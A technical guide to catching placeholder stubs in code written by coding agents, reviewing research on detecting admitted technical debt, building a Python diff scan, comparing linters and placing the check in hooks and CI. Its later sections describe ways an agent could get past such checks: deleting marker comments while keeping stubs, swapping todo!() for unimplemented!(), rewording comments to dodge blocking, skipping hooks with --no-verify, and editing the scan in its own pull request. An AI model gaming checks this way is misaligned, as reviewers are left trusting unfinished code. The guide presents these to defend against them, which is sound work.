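Researchers have moved away from using word lists to detect admitted shortcuts. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt Detection Approaches*, Sutoyo and Capiluppi reviewed 68 studies published between 2014 and mid-2024. They describe a shift to trained classifiers between 2017 and 2019, then to neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They conclude that the newer methods are considerably more accurate.

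The neural network in the table improves on keyword searches because it can recognise related wording that no keyword list contains. It does this by turning each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. Its advantage over MAT was largest where tags were scarce. In JEdit it found 49% of the admissions and MAT found 21%, while in ArgoUML the gap was less than two percentage points.

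Arcelli Fontana and colleagues report the best recent result. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a 2023 language model, on 80% of Maldonado's comments and tested it on the other 20%. Their tool, SALA, had a precision of 0.910, recall of 0.914 and F1 of 0.912. Two earlier trained detectors both had an F1 of 0.785 on the same split.

SALA's F1 is far above MAT's 0.722, but the two figures come from different tests. MAT had no training data, and Guo and colleagues always tested the trained programs on a project left out of the training data. SALA's test comments came from the same ten projects as its training comments, so it could learn each project's habits. Developers also copy comments, which lets a detector raise its score by memorizing them. Islam and colleagues found 15,439 duplicates among their 47,994 comments and made a second version of their data without them to prevent this. Arcelli Fontana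 and colleagues didn't run MAT on their split, so the size of SALA's real lead is unknown.

The results by project suggest that SALA finds admissions that have no tag. Its F1 was 0.882 for JEdit and 0.886 for EMF, the two projects where tags were scarcest and where MAT scored 0.331 and 0.520. For Ant, however, which also has few tags, SALA scored only 0.450, below MAT's 0.603. Arcelli Fontana and colleagues caution that ordinary comments influence these project scores, so the exact differences from MAT mean little. Testing this directly would require separate scores for tagged and untagged admissions, which neither they nor Islam and colleagues provide.

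Language models did much worse when researchers only prompted them. Islam and colleagues tried several sizes of Flan-T5, an open model, with five prompts and up to four worked examples. The best F1 was 0.68, with a recall of 0.52, from a prompt that included MAT's keywords. Models from the GPT and Gemini families erred in the opposite direction, with very high recall and very low precision. They must have caught many admissions that MAT missed, but they also raised a large number of false alarms.

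Such false alarms are hard to avoid because admissions are rare. In that data, 128 of every 10,000 comments admit a debt. A model that flagged all 128 and just 5% of the other 9,872 would raise 494 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Models have improved quickly since these experiments, and a current one may well raise fewer false alarms, but its rate would have to be very low to match a search for TODO.

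Guo and colleagues combined the two approaches, using MAT to pick out the tagged comments and a trained classifier for the rest. With the text-mining program as the second step, average recall rose from 0.650 to 0.724, but the F1 rose only from 0.722 to 0.737 because precision fell. With Maldonado's classifier, the F1 was slightly lower than MAT's alone. The combination helped mainly in projects with few tags, and in JEdit it nearly doubled MAT's recall.

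*Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debts with Jitterbug* (2020) presents a tool that first collects the "easy to find" admissions automatically, with a precision close to 100%. A model then selects the remaining comments most worth reading, and a person decides whether each one admits a shortcut. Jitterbug learns the easy patterns from labelled data, and it found the same four for every project: "todo", "fixme", "hack" and "workaround". The first three are also MAT tags, and replacing MAT's XXX tag with "workaround" gave better results.

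A team without labelled data can use the task tags as labels. Rantala, Mäntylä and Lo, in *Prevalence, Contents and Automatic Detection of KL-SATD*, collected 13,588 tagged comments from 33 repositories, where such comments made up a median of 1.52% of all comments. Words such as "remove", "fix", "maybe" and "probably" were typical of them. The researchers trained a classifier on the tagged comments and used it to look for untagged ones that read like a TODO. No one has to label comments by hand, but the method depends on people wording tagged and untagged admissions alike.

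### Comments about AI-generated code

The studies above deal with software in general. Al Mujahid and Imran looked for admissions connected with AI tools. They ran 196 searches on GitHub for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT" in Python and JavaScript code from November 2022 to July 2025. After removing duplicates, they had 6,540 comments, and 96 (1.47%) contained one of the four task tags.

Two people then read the 96 and rejected 15 as false positives. Ten mentioned an AI tool that nobody had used for the code, and five contained no admission of debt. Only those five count as errors for the tags, so the tags were again quite precise.

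Testing accounts for 21% of the 81 confirmed comments, compared with 2% of Maldonado's. Incomplete code is also somewhat more common (21% against 14%), while design is much less common (41% against 72%). The other 14 comments concern known defects (11) and documentation (3). These shares are rough because there are only 81 comments, but the difference in testing is large and fits the wording of many of them, in which developers have accepted generated code and put off checking it.

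This is the closest the research comes to placeholder markers from coding agents, but it isn't very close, because most of the comments are by people writing about AI-generated code. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested and noted, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". In 19 of the 81 comments, the AI tool is described as helping to reduce technical debt, for example by suggesting a better constant. An agent that leaves `# TODO: call the payment provider` above an empty function usually has no reason to mention ChatGPT or Claude, so these searches would miss its comment.

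The tag filter is the other serious limit. Nobody checked the 6,444 untagged comments for admissions written in ordinary words, so the 81 confirmed comments are a minimum, and the study can't show what share of such admissions carry a tag.

### Admissions and tool findings

Static analysis tools check code against a set of rules without running it. Warnings from SonarQube, one of the most widely used, mostly don't fall in the same places as developers' admitted shortcuts, so they can't replace a search of comments. *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Nakamura, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison by Rantala and others, in which 36% of comments with a task tag were in the context of a SonarQube issue and only 15% directly addressed one.

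So in more than half of the cases where the two coincided, the comment was about something else. SonarQube can detect that a method is too long, and a developer may have written "TODO: split this up" above it. But if the TODO in that method is about supporting a second currency, SonarQube has no rule that could detect the missing feature.

Earlier research seemed to show more agreement. Nakamura and colleagues report that Maldonado's team found that, on average, 69.7% of files with an admission also had at least one of three common design flaws. But the team only checked whether both occurred in the same file, and a long file can contain many unrelated problems.

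TODO searches and SonarQube scans are therefore more useful side by side than as checks on each other. Discarding TODOs that have no SonarQube issue nearby would remove nearly two thirds of them, probably including many about missing features. A file without TODOs can also have many SonarQube issues.

### What carries over to comments written by models

The precision of the tags probably carries over in part, but it covers all types of debt, not just incomplete code. A TODO is good evidence that something remains to be done but much weaker evidence of missing functionality, because incomplete code accounts for only 14% to 19% of the admissions in Maldonado's data, depending on the version. If tags are equally common in all types of debt, a precision of 0.888 for debt in general means that between one in eight and one in six flagged comments concerns incomplete code. Al Mujahid and Imran's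 figures are similar, with 17 such comments among the 96 they found. The share may be higher in a scan of only newly added code, but somebody would have to measure it.

Recall is harder to carry over to AI-generated code. MAT's recall ranged from 0.205 to 0.933 across ten Java projects, almost entirely because the developers' habits differed. A coding agent's habits depend on its model and its instructions. If an agent nearly always writes TODO, a tag search will work as well as it did for ArgoUML. If it mostly uses phrases such as "in a real implementation", recall may be closer to JEdit's, and it could change with the next version of the model.

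Trained detectors have a related weakness because they learned from comments by human developers, whose admissions are often hesitant or rude. A comment such as "In production, this would call the payment API" is neither, and it contains none of the typical words that Rantala and colleagues found. A fine-tuned model might still recognise it as an admission, but SALA's score on old Java comments isn't evidence that it would.

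Repetition can also distort the figures. Islam and colleagues first counted 1,024 admissions, but 409 came from a single project, OpenAPI Generator, which contains hundreds of automatically generated code samples with the same kind of TODO. They removed the project because it would have dominated their results. OpenAPI Generator uses fixed templates, not a language model, but a model that repeats one phrase throughout a repository could have the same effect. A team that tests its scan on such code should count distinct wordings as well as comments. Otherwise, a single search pattern that matches the repeated phrase may make the scan's recall look excellent.

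None of these benchmarks records whether a person or a model wrote each comment, so there are no precision or recall figures for MAT, SALA or a prompted language model on comments known to come from coding agents. There is also no comparison of how well they detect agents' tagged and untagged admissions. The evidence comes mostly from Java code, while the one study of AI-related comments covers Python and JavaScript and reports no recall.

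## Writing the scan, step by step

The scan makes two passes over each changed file. A text pass searches the comments for task tags and telltale phrases, and a tree pass checks whether each changed function does anything. Both passes take about 90 lines of Python and need only the standard library and Git.

### Finding the changed lines

Most projects already contain old markers. The page for *no-warning-comments*, a rule in the popular JavaScript checker ESLint, warns that a large code base written without a policy on such comments may produce hundreds of warnings. People who can't fix every warning get used to them and overlook the important ones. A scan of an agent's work should therefore report markers only in what the agent changed.

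Git gives the position of each change in a header such as `@@ -0,0 +1,35 @@`, which here means 35 new lines starting at line 1. The first function collects these line numbers:

```python
import ast, io, re, subprocess, sys, tokenize

HUNK = re.compile(r"^@@ -\S+ \+(\d+)(?:,(\d+))? @@")

def changed_lines(path):
    diff = subprocess.run(
        ["git", "diff", "--no-color", "--no-ext-diff", "-U0", "HEAD", "--", path],
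        capture_output=True, text=True, check=True).stdout
    lines = set()
    for line in diff.splitlines():
        if match := HUNK.match(line):
            start, count = match.groups(default="1")
            lines.update(range(int(start), int(start) + max(int(count), 1)))
    return lines
```

The option `-U0` leaves out the unchanged lines that Git normally prints around each change. The function compares the file on disk with `HEAD`, the last commit. Git leaves a new file out of this comparison until someone runs `git add` on it.

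Deletions add no lines, so a scan limited to added lines would skip a function if an agent deleted its code and left only the docstring. The call to `max` solves this by marking the line above each deletion as changed. As a result, the scan will occasionally report an old comment on that line.

The scan has to read the whole file, even though it reports only changed lines. A diff can begin in the middle of a long string or a function, and a parser can't reliably interpret such a fragment.

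### The text pass

A plain search for TODO also finds `print("TODO list")`, which is ordinary code in a task manager. A tokenizer prevents this by splitting source code into units and labeling each one as, for example, a name, number, string or comment. The scan can then search only the comments.

```python
WORDS = "TODO|FIXME|HACK|XXX"
TAG = re.compile(rf"\b(?:{WORDS})\b(?!\.\w)")
ISSUE = re.compile(rf"\b(?:{WORDS})\(#\d+\)")
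TELL = re.compile(
    r"in a real \w+|in production,? (?:this|we) would"
    r"|\bsimulat(?:e|ed|ing)\b|\bdummy\b|\bplaceholder\b", re.I)
OMISSION = re.compile(
    r"rest of (?:the )?\w+ unchanged|existing code ?\.\.\.", re.I)

def text_pass(source, changed):
    tokens = tokenize.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(source).readline)
    for kind, text, (line, _), _, _ in tokens:
        if kind != tokenize.COMMENT or line not in changed:
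            continue
        if OMISSION.search(text):
            yield line, "high", "omission comment"
        elif TELL.search(text):
            yield line, "medium", "comment tell"
        elif TAG.search(text) and not ISSUE.search(text):
            yield line, "low", "task tag"
```

The patterns are regular expressions, a compact notation for describing text. In `TAG`, the two `\b` signs make the pattern match only whole words, and the last part rejects file names such as `TODO.md`. Foundry's *TODO/FIXME comments*, a rule for blockchain programs, also skips such file names.

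`TAG` matches only capitals, so it doesn't flag "Copy the todo items after the model", one of the false alarms in the research on MAT, but it misses comments that begin with a lowercase "todo". ESLint's default is a good compromise because it ignores case but checks only the start of the comment.

Python treats docstrings as strings rather than comments, so the text pass skips them. NoEllipsis skips them deliberately, because a docstring may only be describing placeholders. The Python checker Pylint lets users choose, and one of its test configurations, *fixme_docstring.rc*, turns the docstring search on. For code from agents, searching docstrings is probably worth some extra false alarms. Without that search, the tree pass will still find an empty function, but neither pass will find a docstring that reads "simplified version" above a plausible return value.

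The `ISSUE` pattern exempts a tag followed directly by an issue number in parentheses, as in `TODO(#482)`. A looser pattern that accepted any `#` followed by digits would also exempt "TODO: make this button #333333", where the number is a colour. The `ISSUE` pattern can't check whether issue 482 exists. The scan would have to query the issue tracker for that, which is worth doing if agents are free to write the numbers themselves.

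Other projects use different criteria. Ruff, another Python checker, has a rule called *missing-todo-link (TD003)* that accepts a web link or a number on the same line or the next. Its examples put the number after the colon, not inside the parentheses, so a team should test the rule on its own format first. A SonarQube rule accepts a TODO with a person's name, but a name is weak evidence in agent-written code because an agent can add any name it finds in the project.

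### The tree pass

A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, a nested structure in which a file contains functions, a function contains statements, and so on. Python's `ast` module builds one. The next part of the program walks through the tree and checks the body of every changed function:

```python
SEVERITY = {
    "only returns a constant": "high",
    "empty body": "medium",
    "only raises NotImplementedError": "low",
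}

def shape(func):
    body = [s for s in func.body
            if not isinstance(s, ast.Pass)
            and not (isinstance(s, ast.Expr)
                     and isinstance(s.value, ast.Constant))]
    if not body:
        return "empty body"
    if len(body) == 1:
        only = body.pop()
        if (isinstance(only, ast.Raise)
                and "NotImplementedError" in ast.unparse(only)):
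            return "only raises NotImplementedError"
        if isinstance(only, ast.Return) and isinstance(only.value, ast.Constant):
            return "only returns a constant"

def tree_pass(source, changed, tells):
    for func in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if not isinstance(func, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)):
            continue
        lines = set(range(func.lineno, func.end_lineno + 1))
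        abstract = any("abstractmethod" in ast.unparse(d)
                       for d in func.decorator_list)
        if abstract or not lines & changed:
            continue
        found = shape(func)
        if found == "only returns a constant" and not lines & tells:
            continue
        if found:
            yield func.lineno, SEVERITY[found], f"{func.name}: {found}"
```

`shape` first removes `pass`, `...` and the docstring, which have no effect. If nothing is left, the function is empty. If one statement is left, `shape` checks whether it raises `NotImplementedError` or returns a constant. Comments don't appear in Python's syntax tree, so adding one to an empty function doesn't change the result.

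A returned constant counts only if the function also contains a telltale comment, because many finished functions, such as one that gives the program's version number, return constants. The constant check therefore never finds a function that the text pass missed. It only raises a flagged function's severity from medium to high.

Because of this condition, the check would miss a Python version of the HTML validator in Mahmud and colleagues' study, which had only ordinary comments above its `return true`. A team that wants to catch such functions can drop the condition and see how many false alarms it gets. It may also want to extend the check to `return []` and `return {"status": "paid"}`, because Python's parser classifies these as a list and a dictionary, not as constants.

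The test for `abstractmethod` exempts interface definitions such as function 6. Python programmers also leave the body empty under `@overload`, which declares an alternative way to call a function, so the scan needs a second exemption for projects that use it.

### Severity and the report

The last part joins the two passes and prints the file, line, severity and reason for each finding:

```python
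def scan(path):
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as file:
        source = file.read()
    changed = changed_lines(path)
    try:
        text = list(text_pass(source, changed))
        tells = {line for line, _, reason in text if reason == "comment tell"}
        findings = text + list(tree_pass(source, changed, tells))
    except (SyntaxError, tokenize.TokenError) as error:
        findings = [(1, "high", f"file does not parse: {error}")]
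    for line, severity, reason in sorted(findings):
        print(f"{path}:{line}: {severity}: {reason}")

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    scan(path)
```

With all the parts in a file called `scan.py` and the refund feature in `refunds.py`, the commands `git add refunds.py` and `python scan.py refunds.py` print this:

```text
refunds.py:4: low: send_refund: only raises NotImplementedError
refunds.py:5: low: task tag
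refunds.py:8: medium: notify_customer: empty body
refunds.py:11: high: is_already_refunded: only returns a constant
refunds.py:12: medium: comment tell
```

The five lines concern three functions. The severities reflect how dangerous each family is, so the duplicate-refund check ranks highest and the loud error in `send_refund` ranks lowest. Which severities should stop a merge depends on where the scan runs.

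The scan reports any file that doesn't parse. For example, if an agent replaces a function's body with only the comment `# ... existing code ...`, Python rejects the file because a function needs at least one statement. NoEllipsis also looks for unbalanced brackets, leftover markers from a failed merge and unclosed Markdown code fences. A stray code fence suggests that chat formatting has ended up in the source file.

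### The score on the refund example

The refund file has eight functions, and functions 1 to 5 are substitutions. Building the scan in stages shows what each part contributes. A function counts as flagged if the scan reports any line in it.

| Version of the scan | Flagged functions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task tags only | 1, 7 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 0.29 |
| With phrases | 1, 3, 7 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.50 |
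| With structure | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| With exemptions | 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 |

Searching for tags alone finds the missing payment call, but it also flags the finished fee calculation because of its TODO. Adding the phrases catches function 3, whose comment begins "In a real implementation". The tree pass then catches the empty `notify_customer`, but it also falsely flags the abstract method in function 6.

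The exemptions then remove both false alarms without losing any substitutions. This result makes the exemptions look somewhat better than they are, because the only harmless cases in the example are the two they cover. Real code has many other harmless cases, such as a function that does nothing but has to exist because a library requires it.

The issue exemption applies only to the tag, which limits the unfinished code it can hide. If the comment in function 1 read `TODO(#482): call the payment provider`, the text pass would ignore it, but the tree pass would still report the function because all it does is raise an error.

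In the example, three of the five substitutions are announced and the scan finds all three, so its recall can't go higher than 3/5. Function 4 multiplies an amount by 0.92. A function that converts inches to centimetres multiplies by 2.54, and the two have the same syntax tree. Function 4 is wrong only because exchange rates change and the shop asked for the current one, and neither fact is in the file.

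Function 5 returns two invented orders, and its code has the same form as a finished function that returns a fixed list of delivery options. The one faint clue is that it never uses its parameter `customer_id`. SonarQube has a rule against unused parameters, but they are also common in finished code, for example in functions that another program calls with a fixed set of arguments. The clue would also disappear if the agent put `customer_id` into the invented orders.

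### What general linters inspect

Many teams already run a linter, a program that checks source code against a list of rules. Common linters have rules for placeholder markers, but most of them cover only task tags, and teams often have to turn them on.

In Python, Pylint's *fixme / W0511* warning flags tags such as FIXME and XXX, and its `notes-rgx` option accepts additional regular expressions. Pylint's test configuration uses this option to flag a FIXME only if no issue number follows. The option can also hold patterns for telltale comments. Ruff's *line-contains-todo (FIX002)* reports every TODO comment, while TD003 reports only those without a link.

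These rule names are current, but Ruff's are changing. Astral, Ruff's developer, raised the number of default rules from 59 to 413 in version 0.16 and is sorting its rules into new categories. The release notes in *pypi ruff 0.16.5* (2026) list a preview of rules without codes, so a configuration that refers to FIX002 may need an update later. Selecting both rules explicitly is better than relying on the defaults.

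ESLint's rule for warning comments searches for "todo", "fixme" and "xxx" by default. A team can add other terms, such as HACK, and phrases of several words, such as "in a real implementation". The documentation gives "NOT READY FOR PRIME TIME" as a comment the default settings miss. ESLint has frozen the rule and no longer takes feature requests for it.

The second relevant rule has a gap that matters for agents. ESLint's *no-empty-function* doesn't report a function that contains a comment, on the theory that the comment explains why the function is empty. With both rules at their default settings, ESLint would therefore accept this:

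```javascript
function notifyCustomer(email, amount) {
  // Simulate sending the email
}
```

Without the comment, ESLint would report the function. This exception makes sense for code written by people, but in AI-generated code the comment that marks a stub also keeps ESLint from reporting it. ESLint's recommended set includes neither *no-warning-comments* nor *no-empty-function*, so a project that uses only this set runs neither rule.

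SonarSource's *Python static code analysis* lists SonarQube's 414 rules for Python, including separate rules for TODO tags, FIXME tags, empty functions and comments that match a regular expression. A team that already uses SonarQube can use these rules for much of the scan. But the rules work separately, so SonarQube won't rate a telltale comment with a constant below it as more severe than the comment alone.

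Clippy, the standard linter for Rust, has a rule called `clippy::todo` that finds `todo!()` in the code itself. The rule belongs to the "restriction" group, which is off by default and which the documentation advises against enabling as a whole. Teams can turn on the rule individually, and the documentation gives the example of using it as an extra restriction in automated builds.

An agent can satisfy this rule, too, without implementing anything, by replacing `todo!()` with `unimplemented!()`. Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TODO*, which reproduces Clippy's text, suggests this replacement as an alternative to finishing the code. A team should therefore also turn on the companion rule in Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.UNIMPLEMENTED*.

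### Scanners aimed at AI-generated code

NoEllipsis comes closest to the scan above. Its `git-diff` command inspects added lines and searches only comments for phrases. It uses a syntax tree for Python and simpler rules of thumb for the other languages. Its documented priority is "Prefer a miss over a false positive." That is reasonable for a tool that can block a commit, but it makes a clean result weaker evidence that the code is complete.

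slopgate (2026) works mainly from the diff, which makes it fast. It has 155 rules, many of them about other problems such as unsafe database queries and missing test updates, and sorts findings into "block", "warn" and "info". Only Go gets checks based on a syntax tree. For a Python or JavaScript project, slopgate has less information about the surrounding function than a scanner that parses the whole file.

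AntiSlop has the widest list of phrases. It extracts comments with tree-sitter, a library of parsers for many languages, and uses regular expressions for languages without a parser. It scores findings from 1 point for low severity to 50 for critical, so fifty deferrals such as "for now" count as much as one critical stub.

Deslint's *no-placeholder-code* is much narrower. This ESLint add-on looks for JavaScript errors with messages such as "not implemented", "stub" or "coming soon". It misses placeholders that raise no error, such as a payment function that returns `{ status: "paid" }`.

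AI-SLOP Detector has 27 checks, including ones for `pass`, three dots, returned constants and all four task tags, and skips abstract classes. It also combines several measurements into a score for each file, where anything below 30 counts as clean. One of these, called purity, falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, after one critical finding, but it has a weight of only 0.10. In an otherwise perfect file, the finding therefore adds

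100 × (1 − exp(−0.5 × 0.10)) ≈ 4.9

points, plus a separate penalty for matched patterns. A team looking for stubs should read the individual findings and not rely on the total.

The detector also adjusts its weights to a project's history. It treats a committed fix to a flagged problem as a sign that the flag was right, and an ignored flag as a possible false alarm. That makes sense when people read the flags, but if an agent makes most of the commits and nobody reads the results, the detector could learn to discount real stubs.

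| Tool | What it inspects | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint | Task tags, extra patterns | Function bodies, under this rule |
| Ruff | TODO comments, missing links | Comment tells |
| ESLint | Task tags, empty functions | Empty functions with a comment |
| SonarQube | Task tags, extra patterns, empty functions | No link between comment and returned value |
| Clippy | `todo!()` and `unimplemented!()` | Comments, under these rules |
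| NoEllipsis | Comments and function bodies | Weaker outside Python |
| slopgate | Changed lines | Syntax trees only for Go |
| AntiSlop | Comments and stubs | Many phrases off by default |
| Deslint | Thrown errors | Every silent stand-in |
| AI-SLOP Detector | Task tags and function bodies | Comment tells |

None of these projects' documentation gives a precision or recall figure. AntiSlop advertises "zero false positives" for its default settings but publishes only speed measurements, such as 75.6 milliseconds for 10,000 lines. Even MAT's four tags raised some false alarms, so a claim of perfect precision needs evidence. slopgate includes a script that compares its findings on a pull request with those of an online review service. This comparison can help with choosing rules, but it doesn't establish accuracy because both tools can make the same mistake.

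Since there are no published figures, a team can start by running two or three candidates on a file like the refund example. This takes a few minutes and shows which families each one covers.

### When to add a model

A language model can read the same code and report what looks unfinished. *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code* (2025) presents Plothole, a tool that does this with Mistral's coding model, Devstral. The model runs on the developer's own graphics card, so there is no fee per file. Plothole stores its results to skip unchanged files next time.

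The main advantage of a language model is that it can recognize paraphrases, such as "good enough until we hook up the bank", which a pattern for "in a real implementation" misses. It can also read German or Chinese comments that no English phrase list would match, and it doesn't need a separate parser for each programming language.

Plothole's two sample runs suggest that false positives can be a problem, though. On one project it checked 98 files and reported 11 findings in 8 of them. The only high-severity finding was labeled an "explicit TODO/FIXME comment", but the comment read "Get dashboard data". Claude Code, the agent that had written the code, classified it as an ordinary description of working code. Four of the other findings were in test files, where stand-ins are often harmless.

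The second run covered 30 files and produced one finding, again with high severity. Plothole reported that the code accepted any non-empty API key (a password for programs), but the code looked the key up among the registered users. A misleading comment about "debugging" probably caused the model's error. Both high-severity findings wrongly reported missing work, although two runs on one developer's projects are far too few to estimate an error rate. The developer plans to build proper tests for Plothole.

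Some of the medium findings look more useful. For example, two logging functions returned the logger unchanged when they should have added information to it. But according to Plothole, both contained placeholder comments, so a good phrase list might have found them at no cost.

A model's results for the same file can also change from one run to the next, whereas fixed patterns always give the same result. Storing the results hides this variation, but the stored result may be the wrong one. A new version of the model can change the results again.

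One remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. Suppose a model flags a certain stub in 80% of runs and a certain finished function in 5%. If the runs are independent, a majority of three flags the stub with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

and the finished function with a probability of about 0.007. Reporting anything flagged at least once would catch the stub 99% of the time, but the false alarm rate would rise to 14%. The majority vote triples the cost, and it helps less than these numbers suggest when the model makes the same mistake each time. A misleading comment may well fool it in all three runs.

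A model is most worth adding after the fixed patterns are in place, mainly to check changed functions that the patterns didn't flag. Focusing on those functions keeps the cost down and uses the model where it can add something new. The model should also get the user's original request. From the file alone, it can at most flag 0.92 as a possible stand-in. If the input also includes the shop's request for the current exchange rate, the model has enough information to identify function 4 as a substitution.

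## Placing the gate, and what agents do when it blocks them

A scan can run at four points between an agent's edit and the main branch: after each edit, before each commit, on a server when someone opens or updates a pull request, and as a condition for the merge. Earlier scans give the agent quick feedback but are easy to bypass. A required check is much harder to avoid, but an agent can still satisfy it by deleting the placeholder comment and leaving the stub. The gate should therefore let the agent pass if it openly declares unfinished work.

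The program from the previous section prints its findings but never fails, so it can't block anything yet. It also compares each file with the last commit. On a server, the agent has already committed its changes, so that comparison would be empty and every scan would come back clean. These lines fix both problems:

```python
import os

BASE = os.environ.get("SCAN_BASE", "HEAD")
BLOCKING = {"medium", "high"}

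# replaces the loop at the end of the file
sys.exit(any([scan(path) for path in sys.argv[1:]]))
```

`BASE` replaces `"HEAD"` in `changed_lines`, and `scan` now ends with `return any(severity in BLOCKING for _, severity, _ in findings)`. The program now exits with code 1 if it finds anything of medium or high severity, and with 0 otherwise. In the refund file, the findings in `notify_customer` and `is_already_refunded` block the change, while the loud error in `send_refund` only produces a warning.

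### After each edit

Some coding agents let the user attach a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code has an example that runs after each use of the Edit or Write tool. A placeholder scan is fast enough for this (slopgate takes milliseconds), and the agent gets the scan's message while it is still working on the function.

Whether the message reaches the agent depends on the exit code. According to Anthropic's hook reference, code 2 passes the script's error output to Claude. After any other failure code, only the user sees the error and the work continues. The scan above exits with 1, so it needs a small wrapper that changes 1 to 2 and sends the findings to the error output. slopgate also needs one because it exits with 1 for blocking findings and 2 for tool or configuration errors, so without a wrapper Claude would see those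 errors but not the findings.

A hook that runs after an edit can't prevent it, because the new text is already in the file. The example also covers only two editing tools, so it doesn't run when the agent writes a file with a shell command. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, an article about hooks in OpenAI's Codex CLI, includes a sample configuration that covers shell commands as well. It also describes a setting that makes Codex run only the hooks an organisation manages centrally and ignore those of individual users and projects.

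The main drawback of scanning after every edit is that it's often too early. An agent may sensibly write empty functions first and fill them in later, and reporting each one would interrupt it. Omission comments are an exception because they can mean that the edit has just deleted working code. It is reasonable to report those immediately and leave the other markers until the commit.

### Before each commit

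Git can run a pre-commit hook before it creates a commit. If the hook exits with anything but zero, Git cancels the commit. Many teams manage these hooks with a tool that is itself called pre-commit, which reads its settings from a file in the repository:

```yaml
# .pre-commit-config.yaml
repos:
  - repo: local
    hooks:
      - id: placeholder-scan
        name: placeholder scan
        entry: python3 scan.py
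        language: system
        types: [python]
        verbose: true
```

The tool passes the changed Python files to the scan, which usually finishes in about a second. The tool normally hides the output of a successful hook, so without `verbose: true` nobody would see the warnings. The messages go to whoever makes the commit, so if the agent commits, the user may never see them.

This check is easy to avoid. Git's `--no-verify` option skips it, and a fresh copy of the repository, which cloud agents often start from, doesn't have the hook until someone installs it. *Mandatory Use of Git Hooks* (2020) points out that a team can't tell whether someone skipped a local hook, since the owner of a machine can disable anything on it. It recommends enforcing policy on the server.

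### On the server and at the merge

Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds and tests a project on a separate machine when someone proposes a change. This configuration repeats the scan there for every pull request on GitHub:

```yaml
# .github/workflows/placeholder-scan.yml
name: placeholder scan
on: pull_request
jobs:
  placeholder-scan:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    env:
      SCAN_BASE: HEAD^1
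    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          fetch-depth: 2
      - shell: bash
        run: |
          git diff --name-only --diff-filter=d -z "$SCAN_BASE" -- '*.py' |
            xargs -0 python3 scan.py
```

GitHub tests a pull request on a trial merge with the target branch. `HEAD^1` is the target branch before that merge, and `fetch-depth: 2` downloads both versions. The line `shell: bash` is needed because without it, a failed `git diff` would give the scan an empty list of files and the check would pass.

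The job typically takes under a minute, and the result appears on the pull request, where the user, the reviewers and the agent can read it. A failed job doesn't block a merge by itself, so the project should make the check required. The job's name should be unique, because GitHub warns that two jobs with the same name can make the result ambiguous. The job also shouldn't have a condition attached, since a skipped check counts as satisfied.

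| Where the scan runs | Delay | Who sees the message | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each edit | Under a second | The agent | The edit stays in the file |
| Before each commit | About a second | Whoever commits | Cancels the commit, but easy to skip |
| CI | About a minute | Everyone on the pull request | Marks a failure only |
| Required check | About a minute | Everyone on the pull request | Prevents the merge, except for people with bypass rights |

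The scan and its workflow file are in the repository, so an agent can weaken them in the same pull request they are supposed to check. GitHub lets a project assign owners to particular files and require their approval for any change to them. Both files should have an owner, who will have little to review because the files rarely change.

### Written rules or automatic checks

It would be easier to write "no placeholders" in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that controlled studies of such files have had mixed results.

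The "guardrails" in the largest of these studies, *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), are written prohibitions, not automatic checks. The study compared rule files in more than 5,000 runs of Claude Code on bug-fixing tasks. On 58 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, it succeeded in 50.0% of runs without rules and 63.8% with either expert-written rules or rules drawn at random from other projects. When the researchers removed single rules from a set of 18, performance clearly fell only when the rule was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code".

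These results only weakly support any particular rule. No individual difference between a rule file and no rules was statistically significant. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent without rules scored 60.3%, ten points more than in the first, so much of the apparent gain could be noise. Written rules can also make an agent perform worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a one-page rules file and saw no measurable drop in bugs, while one agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

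The evidence is better for checks that return an error message. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that turns the rules in an instruction file into small programs that check the agent's code and commands. In a test on 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, 67.0% of the agent's final changes followed all the rules the tool could check when the agent had only the written rules. With the checks and up to five rounds of feedback, 88.3% did. Feedback from a second language model lowered the figure to 50.3%.

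Sharma scored the results with the same checks that had given the agent feedback, so the 88.3% partly measures how well an agent can satisfy a check after reading its feedback. That ability is a particular concern for a placeholder scan. Reassuringly, the agent also fixed slightly more bugs with the checks than without them (57.3% against 53.0%), as measured by the benchmark's own tests. ContextCov can also stop a command before it runs, and a team could use the same technique to reject `git commit --no-verify`.

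An instruction is still worth adding to tell the agent what to do when it can't finish a function. The check makes sure someone notices if the agent doesn't follow that instruction.

### What to block

The strictest policy, banning all markers, is simple and leaves no room for argument. But only one in six to eight tagged comments concerns incomplete code, as estimated earlier, so a ban would mostly block notes about design, tests or later changes. The quickest way to comply is to delete the note, which loses the team useful information.

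Allowing a TODO with an issue number keeps the note and puts the remaining work on a list where someone can schedule it. This helps because developers rarely return to some of these comments, as Selvanayagam and colleagues found for the first admission in a file. But even if the scan checks that the issue exists, an agent with access to the tracker could open one for every function it doesn't write. That is another reason to exempt only the comment and still flag an empty function below it.

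A third policy is to warn on tags and block on comment tells, as the `BLOCKING` setting above does. A tag is weak evidence about the code below it, whereas a comment tell often sits above code that returns a plausible but wrong answer. However, this policy penalizes the more informative comment. An agent can avoid the block by changing "in a real implementation, this would check past refunds" to "TODO: check past refunds", and the scan then reports only a low-severity tag above the same `return False`.

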